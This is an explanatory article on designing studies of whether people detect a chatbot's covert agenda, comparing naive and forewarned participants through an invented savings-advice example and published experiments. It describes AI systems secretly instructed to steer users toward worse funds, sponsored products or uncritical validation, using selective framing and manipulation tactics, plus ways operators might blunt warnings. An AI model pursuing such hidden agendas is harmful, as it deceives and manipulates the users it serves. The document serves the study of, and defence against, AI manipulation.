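# Forewarned and naive participants in studies of whether people detect an AI's covert agenda

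## What a covert-agenda study is, and what naive and forewarned mean

A covert-agenda study is an experiment in which people talk with an AI system that pursues a goal without disclosing it to them. This goal is the covert agenda. Researchers write it into the system's instructions, measure how far the conversation moves people toward it, and ask afterwards whether anyone noticed. A chatbot's operator usually gives it a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that users do not see, and adding one sentence to that prompt is enough to create a covert agenda.

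Several groups have run experiments of this kind. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots promote a random fifth of the titles in a catalog to people picking an eBook to keep. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine studies on public policy, money and health with 10,101 people. The company used the same method for safety results it published for Gemini 3 Pro.

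Studies differ in what participants know beforehand, as do groups within some studies. A naive participant has not been told that the AI may have a covert agenda. A forewarned participant learned before the conversation that the AI has or may have one. "Naive" refers only to what the researchers told participants, not to how gullible they are, so someone who distrusts every chatbot can still be a naive participant.

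### An invented study of savings advice

Suppose a research group wants to know whether a chatbot can push savers into a particular fund without their noticing. This example is made up, but most of its parts resemble those of real studies, especially the finance experiment by Akbulut and colleagues.

The group advertises on a crowdworking site, where people do short online tasks for pay, and recruits 800 adults to try out a chatbot that gives savings advice. All 800 agree to the same consent form, which covers the task, the pay, the storage of their conversations and their right to stop at any point, but doesn't mention that some of the chatbots have a hidden goal. A computer then randomly assigns each person a chatbot and, separately, a text to read before using it, which creates four groups of 200.

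Naive participants read a cover story, meaning a false or incomplete account of what the study is for. Here, they read that they are helping to test a savings adviser before its launch. (Akbulut and colleagues told their participants that they were beta testing an AI-driven investment platform.) Forewarned participants read the same text and two further sentences: "AI advisers can be set up to steer people toward a particular product. The one you are about to use may have been." This is a general warning because it raises the possibility of steering without identifying the product. A specific warning would name the fund. The warning uses the word "may" because half of the forewarned participants will use a chatbot with no agenda, and it has to be true for them too.

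Everyone then sees two invented funds, Alder and Birch, which hold much the same shares and have grown at much the same rate. Alder charges 1.5 percent a year and Birch 0.3 percent, so almost anyone would do better in Birch. Each participant divides an imaginary $1,000 between them, which records their preferences before the chatbot could influence them. The American participants in the DeepMind study also split a hypothetical $1,000 between two fictitious funds, but one was safe and the other risky, so a sensible person could have preferred either. Making one option plainly worse, as in the savings study, lets the researchers count steering as harm. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also built each of their scenarios this way, with one best option and three harmful ones.

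Each participant then talks with the chatbot for at least five exchanges. For half of the participants, the chatbot's system prompt includes an instruction to get the user to put the money in Alder and not to reveal that aim. When someone asks about costs, this chatbot may give both fees correctly, remark that they are small beside a decade of growth, and then spend three replies on how calmly Alder's managers handled the last crash. The other half are in the clean condition, a comparison group whose AI has no covert agenda. Their chatbot runs on the same model, has the same information about the two funds, and has instructions to help the user choose whichever suits them. Sabour and colleagues used a "neutral agent" for this comparison.

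Some studies use a comparison group that doesn't use a chatbot. In the DeepMind experiments, the control group turned over cards with arguments that favored one of the options. Comparison with a group like this helps measure how much a chatbot influences people. But a study that relies on such a group cannot count false alarms, because the participants had no chatbot to wrongly accuse of a covert agenda.

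After the conversation, each participant divides the $1,000 again, and the fund with the larger share counts as their choice. The choice can be more informative when it involves real money. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, offered people a small bonus that they could keep or stake on the strategy they had just chosen.

The suspicion questions come next, beginning with vague ones such as "What did you make of the adviser?" If a participant voices a suspicion at this point, before any question has mentioned manipulation or bias, it is a spontaneous detection. The questionnaire then asks outright whether the adviser had a goal that it did not tell the participant about and, if so, what the goal was. Salvi and colleagues similarly asked first whether people had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and then asked those who said yes which books the system had favored.

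The study ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers tell participants what they hid and why. People in the clean condition get one too, since they accepted the same incomplete account of the study. DeepMind's participants received a video, a text and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood the debriefing. Salvi and colleagues also let people reconsider at this point whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead.

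The savings study yields three outcomes:

- The **detection rate** is the share of participants facing a covert agenda who say there was one. If 30 of the 200 naive participants with the Alder chatbot say so, it is 15 percent.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of participants in the clean condition who say there was a covert agenda. If 10 of the 200 naive participants with the clean chatbot say so, it is 5 percent.
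- The **model's success** is how far the AI moves beliefs or choices toward its covert goal, compared with a control group. If 120 of those 200 people with the Alder chatbot choose Alder, against 70 of the 200 with the clean one, it is 25 percentage points.

Studies have to measure detection and success separately. One saver may notice the chatbot's agenda and still buy Alder because the case for it sounded good, while another may notice nothing and buy Birch because of the fee.

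### What a covert agenda is not

Open persuasion does not count as a covert agenda, however hard the chatbot pushes. An adviser that says it works for Alder has an agenda but has disclosed it. Whether its methods are fair is a separate question. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and relies on facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They treat deception as a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. A covert agenda does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because a chatbot can serve a hidden goal using only true statements. In one of their conditions, the model had a covert goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The Alder chatbot, which quotes correct fees and tells stories about calm managers, may never say anything false,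 so a participant who checks its facts may find nothing wrong.

An agenda is still covert in this sense when participants are forewarned, because the warning comes from the researchers, not the chatbot. The chatbot behaves exactly as it does with naive participants, so the two groups can be compared.

An honest mistake also differs from a covert agenda. If the clean chatbot gives Birch's fee as 3 percent by mistake, the error may well push people into Alder, but it doesn't come from a goal. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned participants that language models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have motives beyond giving accurate information. The distinction also matters for scoring, because a participant who complains that the adviser was bad at arithmetic has found a fault but has not detected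 an agenda.

A model can lean toward one option even though nobody told it to. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, more than a quarter of the financial decisions shifted to a harmful option even after a conversation with the neutral agent, and the researchers name biases already present in the model as a possible influence. So "clean" means only that nobody assigned the AI a covert goal. Its advice may still be unbalanced, and some responses counted as false alarms may be fair reactions to a real slant.

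Hiding an agenda is different from hiding that the speaker is an AI. Everyone in the savings study knows that the adviser is a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment with 1,500 people, treated the two separately. Its chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it, while another was told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Someone who reads only the label learns that the speaker is an AI, but not what its operator wants from the conversation.

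### Why the instructions matter

All four groups in the savings study might answer the direct question as follows. The numbers, like the funds, are invented.

| | Said there was a covert agenda: Alder chatbot | Said there was a covert agenda: clean chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 30 of 200 (15%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Forewarned | 90 of 200 (45%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

With the same chatbot and prompt, 85 percent of people in the naive groups failed to detect the agenda, while nearly half of the forewarned people it tried to steer saw one. A paper that reported only the naive groups would therefore make the model look much stealthier than a paper that reported only the forewarned groups. A detection rate means little unless readers know what participants were told beforehand, and readers can't use it to rank two models whose testers gave different instructions.

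The warning added 30 points to the detection rate, but it also added 25 points to the share of people who reported suspicion of a chatbot with no covert agenda (right-hand column). Much of the increase in detection may therefore just reflect a greater readiness to say yes. To separate the two effects, researchers measure sensitivity (d'), which is how well people tell the two chatbots apart, and criterion (c), which is how much evidence they need before they report suspicion.

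Real studies show similar gaps. In the eBook experiment, people who got no warning scored 17.9 percent on a measure of how accurately they identified the promoted titles, and people who got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels scored 35.1 percent. Because that second group had both, the gap cannot be credited to the warning alone.

The usual reason for expecting a warning to matter comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how to cope with them, and use this knowledge when someone tries to persuade them. Recognizing a tactic changes how they interpret the exchange. A saver who thinks an adviser is neutral hears "Plenty of people in your position go for Alder" as reassurance, while one who suspects a motive hears a sales line. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which applies the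 model to chatbots that adapt to their users' bodily signals, adds that forewarning can lead people to argue back. But people don't always resist. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that most results show more coping and less favorable views of the marketer, but that the findings vary considerably. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson report four studies in which thinking about persuasion could make people find a seller more credible. They also describe persuasion knowledge as something people use whenever they believe they are targets, and a forewarned saver can believe that of the clean chatbot as easily as of the one with a covert agenda.

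Anyone who designs or judges a covert-agenda study has three questions to answer. The first is whether a warning makes people better at spotting an agenda or only quicker to suspect one, and whether the model still influences them. The second is which condition is closer to real use, where people get no briefing before the chat but many have heard that chatbots can be biased. The third is whether it is justified not to tell naive participants about the possible agenda, given that they agreed to test a savings adviser and the model steered some of them toward the worse fund.

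## Writing the warning

Forewarned participants in the savings study read two sentences about steering before they used their chatbot. The researchers could have told them less, such as only that the adviser was an AI, or much more, up to the exact wording of its system prompt. A paper might describe participants as "warned" in any of these cases, even though they would have known very different things before the conversation.

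The table gives six versions for the savings study, starting with the one that tells participants least.

| Instruction | Wording for the savings study | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | "You are talking to an AI, not a person." | Does it matter that people know the adviser is a machine? |
| General warning | "Companies can set up AI advisers to steer people toward a product." | Would public education about AI help? |
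| Stated chance | "We told half of the advisers in this study to push one of the funds." | How well can people on the lookout tell a steering chatbot from a clean one? |
| Specific warning | "We told this adviser to get you to choose Alder." | Can people resist an aim they know about? |
| Quoted instructions | The lines about Alder from the system prompt | Would it help if operators had to publish their chatbots' instructions? |
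| Flags during the chat | A tag under a reply: "This plays down Alder's fee." | Does a protective tool work? |

### What each version tells people

A participant who sees only an **identity label** is still naive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this kind of label because the European Union's AI Act has, since August 2, 2026, required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The label described the conversation partner as "an AI chatbot, not a person". It also worked as a kind of placebo, because another group saw the same card with the chatbot's purpose and instructions added. The difference between the two groups therefore comes from the added text, not from having to stop and read a card.

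A **general warning** doesn't tell people whether they are about to encounter a hidden agenda. Orchinik and Rand wrote theirs about language models as a class: "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." A general warning suits research on public education, because teachers and organizers of public information campaigns can't know which chatbots people will use.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested banners of increasing severity. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot secretly instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The mildest banner was an identity label that read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The next read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The most severe repeated that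 line and added that such behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Only the middle step told participants anything new about how the chatbot behaves. The last step gave them a reason to care, so a designer who wants a "stronger" warning has to decide whether to strengthen the information or the reason to care. None of the banners mentioned that somebody had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. The word "may" was also too weak, since every participant's chatbot had that instruction.

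The two more explicit banners lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably weaken its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a bias exists but doubt that it applies to them. A **stated chance** leaves less room for that doubt because it is about the chatbot the participant will use. It is still a general warning because it doesn't name the goal. It suits a study of detection best because participants know the chatbot may have an agenda and have to work out from the conversation whether it does.

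With a **specific warning**, participants no longer have to work out the AI's agenda. Orchinik and Rand showed one group the general text followed by a statement that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or disagree) with a particular question. Asking these participants whether the AI had an agenda tests their memory, but researchers can still learn whether the AI persuades people who know its aim. In a study with a clean condition, a specific warning also needs a "may": "This adviser may have instructions to get you to choose Alder." Participants would then know which agenda to look for, but not whether the adviser had it.

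**Quoted instructions** reveal the method as well as the aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the fuller card began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, said the chatbot had been told not to mention its purpose, and reproduced the first part of the system prompt. The last line said the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. This is close to the most anyone could disclose before a conversation, so it suits research on what a disclosure law could achieve at best. The researchers point out that a real disclosure would depend on what the operator chose to report.

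**Flags during the chat** show people where the steering happens. Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", but they did not mark the sentences that promoted them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does. Its 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. For about half of them, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure it used (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden motive it might serve.

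A study like this measures how well people use a detector rather than how well they spot tactics on their own. The detector was better than any that exists outside a laboratory, because the chatbot had to choose its tactic before it wrote each reply and the interface took its flags from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was only moderate (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model given the same job hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

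### When to show it

Orchinik and Rand showed their warning once, before the chat. Ibrahim and colleagues kept a banner above the conversation from start to finish. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* did both, with a card that stayed up for at least ten seconds and then a banner above and below the messages. A one-time warning resembles a past lesson that people have to remember for themselves, while a banner resembles something a design rule would require companies to put in their chat windows.

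Smith and colleagues waited until the chatbot's third reply before showing a notice in the middle of the screen. Tags appeared at the same time on any earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic, so participants could see that the manipulation had begun while the chat still felt ordinary. They based the timing on interviews with 12 people who had tried a prototype. The interviewees disliked repeated interruptions, rarely used a detailed side panel, and sometimes got the first notice before they had finished reading the reply that triggered it. In the final version, the notice appears a little later and is the only interruption, and everything else is optional.

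When the notice comes late, participants are naive for the first part of the conversation and forewarned for the rest, so a suspicion they report at the end could have started in either part. Researchers can't easily resolve this by asking about suspicions just before the notice appears, because the question would itself be a warning.

The problem with early warnings is that people can read them and leave. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 percent of the unwarned group dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3 percent of the group given the general warning and 11.6 percent of the group given the specific one. Differences of this size could be chance. But if the most suspicious people leave, the warning will look weaker than it is, so researchers should record where people quit. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, only 5 of the 1,025 people who reached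 a card left while it was on the screen.

None of these studies varied the timing while keeping the wording the same, so they can't show which moment works best.

### Whether to state the odds

The word "may" in a warning leaves participants to guess how common covert agendas are, and that guess strongly affects their answers. Suppose a participant has a sensitivity (d') of 1, which means she can tell chatbots with an agenda from those without one modestly well. She weighs the evidence perfectly and wants to be right as often as possible. If she believes that half of the chatbots have an agenda, she should report one whenever the conversation fits an agenda better than it fits honest advice. If the evidence from each kind of conversation follows a bell curve of the same width, as the standard model assumes, she will detect 69 percent of the covert agendas and wrongly accuse 31 percent of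 the chatbots without one.

If she believes that only one chatbot in ten has an agenda, she should accuse a chatbot only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely with an agenda as without one. She'll then detect about 4 percent of the agendas and accuse fewer than 1 percent of the chatbots that don't have one. Her criterion (c) has changed, but her ability to tell the two kinds of chatbot apart hasn't. Real people don't weigh evidence this neatly, but the example shows how much a detection rate can depend on how common participants assume agendas are when the researchers don't tell them.

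None of the five studies discussed here told participants what share of the AIs had an agenda. A laboratory study of detection probably should, and the figure has to be true. If half of the savings advisers have an agenda, the warning can say so, and all participants then start from the same expectation. People outside a laboratory don't get such a figure, so a study of how they react to an ordinary public warning would do better to say that an adviser "may" have an agenda.

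### Tips, labels and other additions

Warnings often include advice on what to look for. Orchinik and Rand, for example, end their general warning by telling participants that models may be selective, "emphasizing one side of an issue". Since the warning also mentions honest mistakes, a participant who resisted the AI may have suspected a motive, noticed that the arguments were one-sided, or become warier of errors. The experiments show that the warning as a whole works, but not which part of it is responsible.

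This matters even more for detection, because a good tip improves sensitivity, whereas a bare warning may only lower the criterion. Tips can also fit the test too closely. Savers who read "Watch for advisers who mention a fee and then change the subject" would be good at detecting the Alder chatbot's agenda, but might do no better than anyone else with a chatbot that used flattery.

The package that Salvi and colleagues used is harder still to interpret, because the "Sponsored" labels already showed participants which books the chatbot favored. The warned and unwarned groups also came from separate experiments, the second starting about two weeks after the first ended, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive a warning. Measuring the briefing's contribution would require four groups recruited together: one with the briefing, one with the labels, one with both and one with neither.

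A less demanding design builds each text on the one before, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their banners. The difference between neighboring groups can then be attributed to the added words, but if one step adds several elements, the design can't separate their effects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a single step added the aim, the method and the order to conceal, and the researchers credit the result to all three together. Smith and colleagues likewise can't tell whether the tags, the explanations or the running summary protected people.

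Bundling a warning with other measures can be reasonable. If a regulator proposes a briefing together with labels, an experiment on exactly that combination tests the proposal, but it can't show whether warnings work on their own.

### Keeping the model blind to the warning

The model's input must not reveal which participants the researchers have warned. Otherwise the two groups differ both in what they know and in which chatbot they face, and researchers cannot tell which difference produced the result. A model given signs that its user is suspicious might push its agenda less, confess when asked or prepare a better excuse.

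*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* solved this by keeping two systems apart. The survey platform displayed the cards and banners, while a separate server held the prompt and passed messages to and from the model. That server never received the participant's group assignment. When the researchers later compared the transcripts, the chatbot's opening messages and its messages overall were about the same length in every group, as one would expect if the model had no information about the warning.

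Salvi and colleagues used different system prompts for warned and unwarned participants, so their models were not blind to condition. The prompt for unwarned participants forbade any mention of sponsorship and told the model that users had consented to being deceived. The prompt for warned participants omitted both points and told the model to disclose that a book was sponsored whenever it mentioned the book. On most measures this changed little. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books in the unwarned group and 64 words longer in the warned group. But in the warned group, the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which would have made no sense without the disclosure.

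Forewarned people write different things, so even a blind model responds to them differently. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 15.5 percent of those who had read the chatbot's instructions used phrases of open disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1 percent of those who saw no card. The chatbot therefore had to answer objections more often in the first group. Researchers need not remove this difference, because it is one way a warning takes effect.

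A study has to report how its model handles resistance. Smith and colleagues instructed their chatbot to back off when a participant resisted. If the flags led people to object more often, the chatbot would also have backed off more often, and some of the 78 percent reduction in belief change may come from that. The same flags could have looked much less useful with a chatbot instructed to push harder when challenged.

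Researchers sometimes want to study adaptation itself. A company that has to display a warning knows that its customers have seen it, and can write its system prompt accordingly. The savings researchers could add a group that reads the same warning but uses a chatbot whose system prompt mentions it. The difference between this group and the ordinary forewarned group would show how much of the warning's protection an operator can undo.

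### Checking that people read it and that it was news

A warning can fail because people skip it or because they already know what it tells them. The two failures look the same in the results, so a study needs to check for each.

Researchers usually check whether participants read a warning by asking at the end what they saw. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 97.8 percent of the group with the identity label remembered it, but 29.5 percent of the group with no label also remembered one. People in the second group knew that they had talked to an AI, and many presumably inferred that there must have been a label, so correct recall of the label is not conclusive evidence of reading. Only 79.1 percent of the group with the fuller card recalled its disclosure of the chatbot's purpose, but few of those correct answers are likely to have been guesses, because just 1.4 percent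 of the label-only group falsely remembered such a disclosure. The researchers could make these comparisons because they also put the recall questions to people who had not seen each text.

Dropping the participants who fail the check undoes the random assignment. Those who remember a warning may be more careful readers in general, and nobody can identify their equivalents in the unwarned group. The researchers therefore kept everyone and adjusted the estimate. Compared with the label alone, the fuller card reduced attitude change by 6.66 points and raised the share who reported seeing a disclosure of purpose by 77.7 percentage points. Dividing 6.66 by 0.777 gives an estimated reduction of 8.57 points among people whom the card made aware of the chatbot's purpose. This assumes that the card had no effect on people who later failed to recall it, which may not be true, because a warning can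 make someone cautious even if they later forget it.

To learn whether a warning gives people new information, researchers have to find out what people believe without it. In every group, including the unlabeled one, 98 to 99 percent of participants said they had talked with an AI chatbot. The identity label therefore gave them almost no new information, and its failure to reduce persuasion is weak evidence about labels in settings where people can't tell whether they are talking with an AI.

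Even the disclosure of purpose was only partly new to participants. They rated statements such as "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy" from 1 to 7. Those who saw no card averaged about 4.6, already above the midpoint, and those who read the instructions averaged roughly 0.6 higher. The researchers had presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", which hinted at its purpose, and a chatbot that argues for one side throughout tends to reveal its aim. Smith and colleagues had the same problem with their prototype, whose manipulation was so blatant that people saw little reason to open the explanations. They made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

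Recruitment can also forewarn participants. Salvi and colleagues accepted only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, which amounts to a mild warning for everyone, including the group that got no briefing. The safest way to measure such prior beliefs is to ask a separate pilot group from the same pool how likely they think it is that the adviser has a hidden aim. Asking the main participants before the chat would forewarn all of them.

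## Keeping naive participants naive and asking what they noticed

Researchers can leave the warning out of the naive groups' instructions and still forewarn them by accident. If the savings study were titled "Trust and bias in AI financial advice", everyone who signed up would start the chat looking for bias. The naive groups would then detect more than people who had no warning at all, and the warning would seem to add less than it does.

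### How the purpose leaks out

The title and consent form are the first places to check for clues to what a study is testing. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product adverts into its answers, but recruited people for a study of the chatbot's "personality" and used the same word in the consent form's title. The form disclosed that they had withheld or altered some information, but gave no hint of what it concerned, so even a participant who read it closely had no particular reason to think of advertising.

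Participants also read on the form that the researchers might have tuned the chatbot to have a personality and share their interests. That gave them an innocent explanation if the chatbot seemed oddly enthusiastic about, say, a brand of shoes. Users of an ordinary chatbot lack this explanation and might suspect an advert sooner. A good cover story explains why the study exists without giving participants an innocent reason for the behaviour the agenda produces. An example is "You are testing a savings adviser before its launch", which doesn't explain why the adviser would prefer one fund.

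Questionnaires before the chat may also make participants suspicious. Sabour and colleagues gave participants scales on attitudes to AI and on susceptibility to social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or passwords. They had reason to ask early because they used such answers to balance their groups. Researchers who need the same information could collect it a week before in a survey with a different title. If they ask after the chat instead, the chat may change the answers.

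Participants may also stop believing the cover story once they see how the AI behaves. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, people secretly play the part of the machine. For one such study, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) hired customer-support workers to pose as an AI travel assistant. Most of the participants who saw through it noticed a worker's typo or slow reply. Participants may also notice a covert agenda because it doesn't fit the task. Tang and colleagues' chatbot inserted a plug for Canva, a design tool, into a teacher's cover letter. One participant complained about product links in a cover letter but found them useful in advice on cleaning a bathroom. A detection rate therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose.

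People who take part in many paid studies learn from debriefings that a stated purpose such as "help us test a new product" may not be the full purpose. Tang and colleagues screened by approval rating, which keeps out careless participants but not experienced ones. The savings researchers could ask participants at the very end how many of their earlier studies had turned out to have a hidden purpose, then check whether those with more such experience detected the agenda more often. They could also recruit some people elsewhere, as Sabour and colleagues did by using poster advertisements on WeChat, the Chinese social media platform, alongside a crowdworking site.

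Public knowledge of chatbots also changes. One participant in the advert study found the advertising "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that", which was a reasonable clue in 2024. By May 2026, OpenAI was rolling out adverts in ChatGPT, though it said they would not alter the replies. That month, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) described the study for general readers and gave tips for spotting a hidden advert. Someone who had read it would still count as naive in a new study, but would know much more than most people did two years earlier. Two naive groups recruited years apart may differ for this reason alone.

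Debriefing permanently ends a participant's naivety. A study that puts the same people through both conditions has to run the naive round first, and any improvement in the second round could come from practice as well as from the warning. Debriefed participants can also tell others. Tang and colleagues let only three people take part at a time, so 200 half-hour sessions needed at least 33 hours, long enough for someone to post about the adverts. Running many sessions at once shortens that time. Researchers could instead delay the debriefing until everyone has finished, but that leaves people deceived for longer.

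Questions can spoil a later round in the same way. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, each participant had three conversations, and the researchers asked for overall impressions only after the last. If they had asked about hidden motives after the first, everyone would have gone into the second and third forewarned.

Before the main study, the savings researchers can show the advertisement, consent form and cover story to a few dozen people who won't take part and ask them to guess what the study is about. If several mention steering or bias, the materials reveal too much and need rewriting.

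### What excluding suspicious people does

Khadpe and colleagues studied how describing an AI as, for example, a "toddler" or a "trained professional" changes what people think of it. At the end, they asked participants how they thought the system worked technically, which let people voice doubts without suggesting any. Two coders read the answers and identified the same 13 people as suspecting that a human was behind the system, and the researchers dropped them. They report a suspicion level of 10.4 percent, which matches 13 out of 125, the minimum sample size they had calculated. But 140 people remained after the exclusions, and 13 out of 153 (the 140 plus the 13 dropped) is 8.5 percent.

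Dropping participants who believed a human was typing made sense, because they weren't giving an opinion of an AI. In a covert-agenda study, however, suspicion is one of the outcomes, so excluding suspicious participants removes the people who detected the agenda.

Of the 200 naive savers who used the Alder chatbot, 30 said it had a covert agenda. If the researchers excluded the 20 most outspoken as "suspicious", the detection rate would fall from 15 percent to 5.6 percent (10 of 180). The chatbot would probably also look more persuasive. If 6 of those 20 had picked Alder, for example, the share choosing Alder would rise from 60 percent (120 of 200) to 63 percent (114 of 180). The clean group would lose fewer people, because its chatbot gave them less to be suspicious of, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

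Participants can be suspicious of different things. Someone who says "The adviser wanted me in Alder" has detected the agenda. Someone who says "You're testing whether I fall for bad advice" is guessing what the researchers are doing, possibly prompted by the consent form. Someone who says "I think a person was typing" doubts that the adviser is an AI. Researchers should record each kind of suspicion separately, keep everyone in the main analysis, and report a second analysis without those who doubted that they were talking to an AI.

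People who withdraw their data after the debriefing can distort the results in the opposite direction. Tang and colleagues rightly let participants do this with full pay, and lost 21 of 200 people because they withdrew, rushed through the session or didn't use the chatbot. If the people who feel most deceived are the most likely to withdraw, the detection rate among the rest will be too high. Papers should therefore report how many people in each group withdrew.

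### Why asking about manipulation is a warning

The naive condition matters because people seldom consider whether someone is deceiving them. They presume that what they hear is basically honest, a habit that Levine (2014) calls the truth-default and considers useful because it makes communication efficient. People usually start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to deceive or a claim that doesn't make sense.

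*Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare, 2019) reports that people seldom assess honesty unless prompted. Researchers can study this by showing people a video, asking them to list whatever went through their minds, and searching the lists for words related to deception. Asking "Was the speaker honest?" instead would show what people conclude once they consider the question, but not whether they would have considered it on their own.

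Asking "Did the adviser try to manipulate you?" has the same effect. A saver who had thought nothing of the stories about Alder's calm managers may now remember them and see a pattern. She would then truthfully answer yes, even though she suspected nothing when she chose her fund. In the advert study, participants mostly didn't see the adverts negatively until they reached the questions about products and advertising.

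But a direct question doesn't make everyone suspicious. According to IAI's *When to believe lies*, an essay on the theory, people in lie-detection experiments believe more often than they doubt, even when researchers warn them of possible lies and ask them to judge. They are right 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The theory is about people listening to other people, and they may trust chatbots less. In the British experiment on chatbot labels, even the unwarned participants leaned toward saying that their chatbot was trying to influence them. But they were asked directly, so their answers don't show whether they would have mentioned it unprompted.

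### An order for the questions

Since every question about bias gives something away, the least revealing ones should come first. The savers should choose their fund before they see any of them, or the questions could change the choice. The savings study could then ask:

1. **"What do you think the adviser was trying to do in your conversation?"** Most people will write something like "help me pick a fund". Any suspicion voiced here is a spontaneous detection. The wording does hint that the adviser had a purpose, so a cautious researcher could begin with "What did you make of the adviser?"
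2. **"Did the adviser treat the two funds evenly, or did it favor one?"** This picks up people who noticed a slant but saw no motive behind it. Every answer from here on is prompted.
3. **"Did the adviser have a goal that it did not tell you about? If so, what was it?"** The yes-or-no part supplies the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The second part checks whether people who say yes have found the right goal.
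4. **"How sure are you, from 0 to 100, that the adviser had a hidden goal?"** Everyone answers this, including those who have just said no, because a "no" at 45 means something different from a "no" at 2.

Each question needs its own screen, with no way back. Otherwise, people who reach the third question can return to the first and add a suspicion they didn't have when they answered it.

Naming an AI's goal is harder than sensing that it has one. One person whom Smith and colleagues interviewed about their prototype said they "had the feeling that it was trying to push me ...". In the savings study, though, a saver with no idea could name Alder by luck, because there are only two funds. To account for this, the researchers can ask savers what gave the adviser away and compare how often people in the clean condition also name Alder.

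They could add a fifth question asking whether the suspicion first arose during the chat, after it, or while reading these questions. Memory for such things is unreliable, but the answers would give a rough idea of how many detections the questionnaire produced. For a firmer test, they could randomly assign some participants to start at the third question. If those participants say yes as often as the ones who answered the first two questions beforehand, those questions made little difference.

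Before reading any answers to the open question, researchers should write rules for which ones count as detections. Under the definition used here, an answer counts only if it attributes a motive. "It kept bringing up Alder, so I guess they pay it" counts, but "It kept bringing up Alder" does not, because it only describes what the adviser did. Two people should apply the rules without knowing which chatbot each participant used.

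### What people volunteer

Sabour and colleagues measured spontaneous detection with a comparison group, which is rare. Their 233 participants talked with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, a place to buy clothes online) or emotional problems (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend, criticism at work). One agent was neutral, a second had a hidden aim, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of 11 manipulation tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

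Afterwards, the researchers asked one open question about helpfulness and another about overall impressions, neither of which mentioned manipulation. They then counted the participants who mentioned a sign of influence in their impressions, such as the agent seeming to have an ulterior motive.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and set tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial tasks | 0 of 40 (0%) | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 11 of 38 (28.9%) |
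| Emotional tasks | 1 of 39 (2.6%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 4 of 41 (9.8%) |

The numbers of people follow from the percentages and the group sizes. (The main text of the paper gives 2.5 and 9.7 percent for two of the emotional groups, apparently by rounding down.)

Only one of the 79 people with a neutral agent voiced suspicion. If the scales on AI and social engineering had put participants on their guard, more of these people would probably have said something, so the scales seem to have revealed little about the study's purpose. They could still have made people more alert to the agents that did have an aim.

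The groups are too small for fine comparisons. In the financial tasks, five people detected the agenda without the tactics and eleven with them, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.27). Five of 38 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 27 percent. In the emotional tasks, the three groups don't differ reliably.

The researchers conclude that the agents' influence was more covert in the emotional tasks. That may be right, but people may also find it easier to put a suspicion into words when an AI is promoting a product. Someone who feels pushed toward an expensive fitness tracker can guess who profits, but it is much less clear who would gain if an AI encouraged a person to blame herself for criticism at work.

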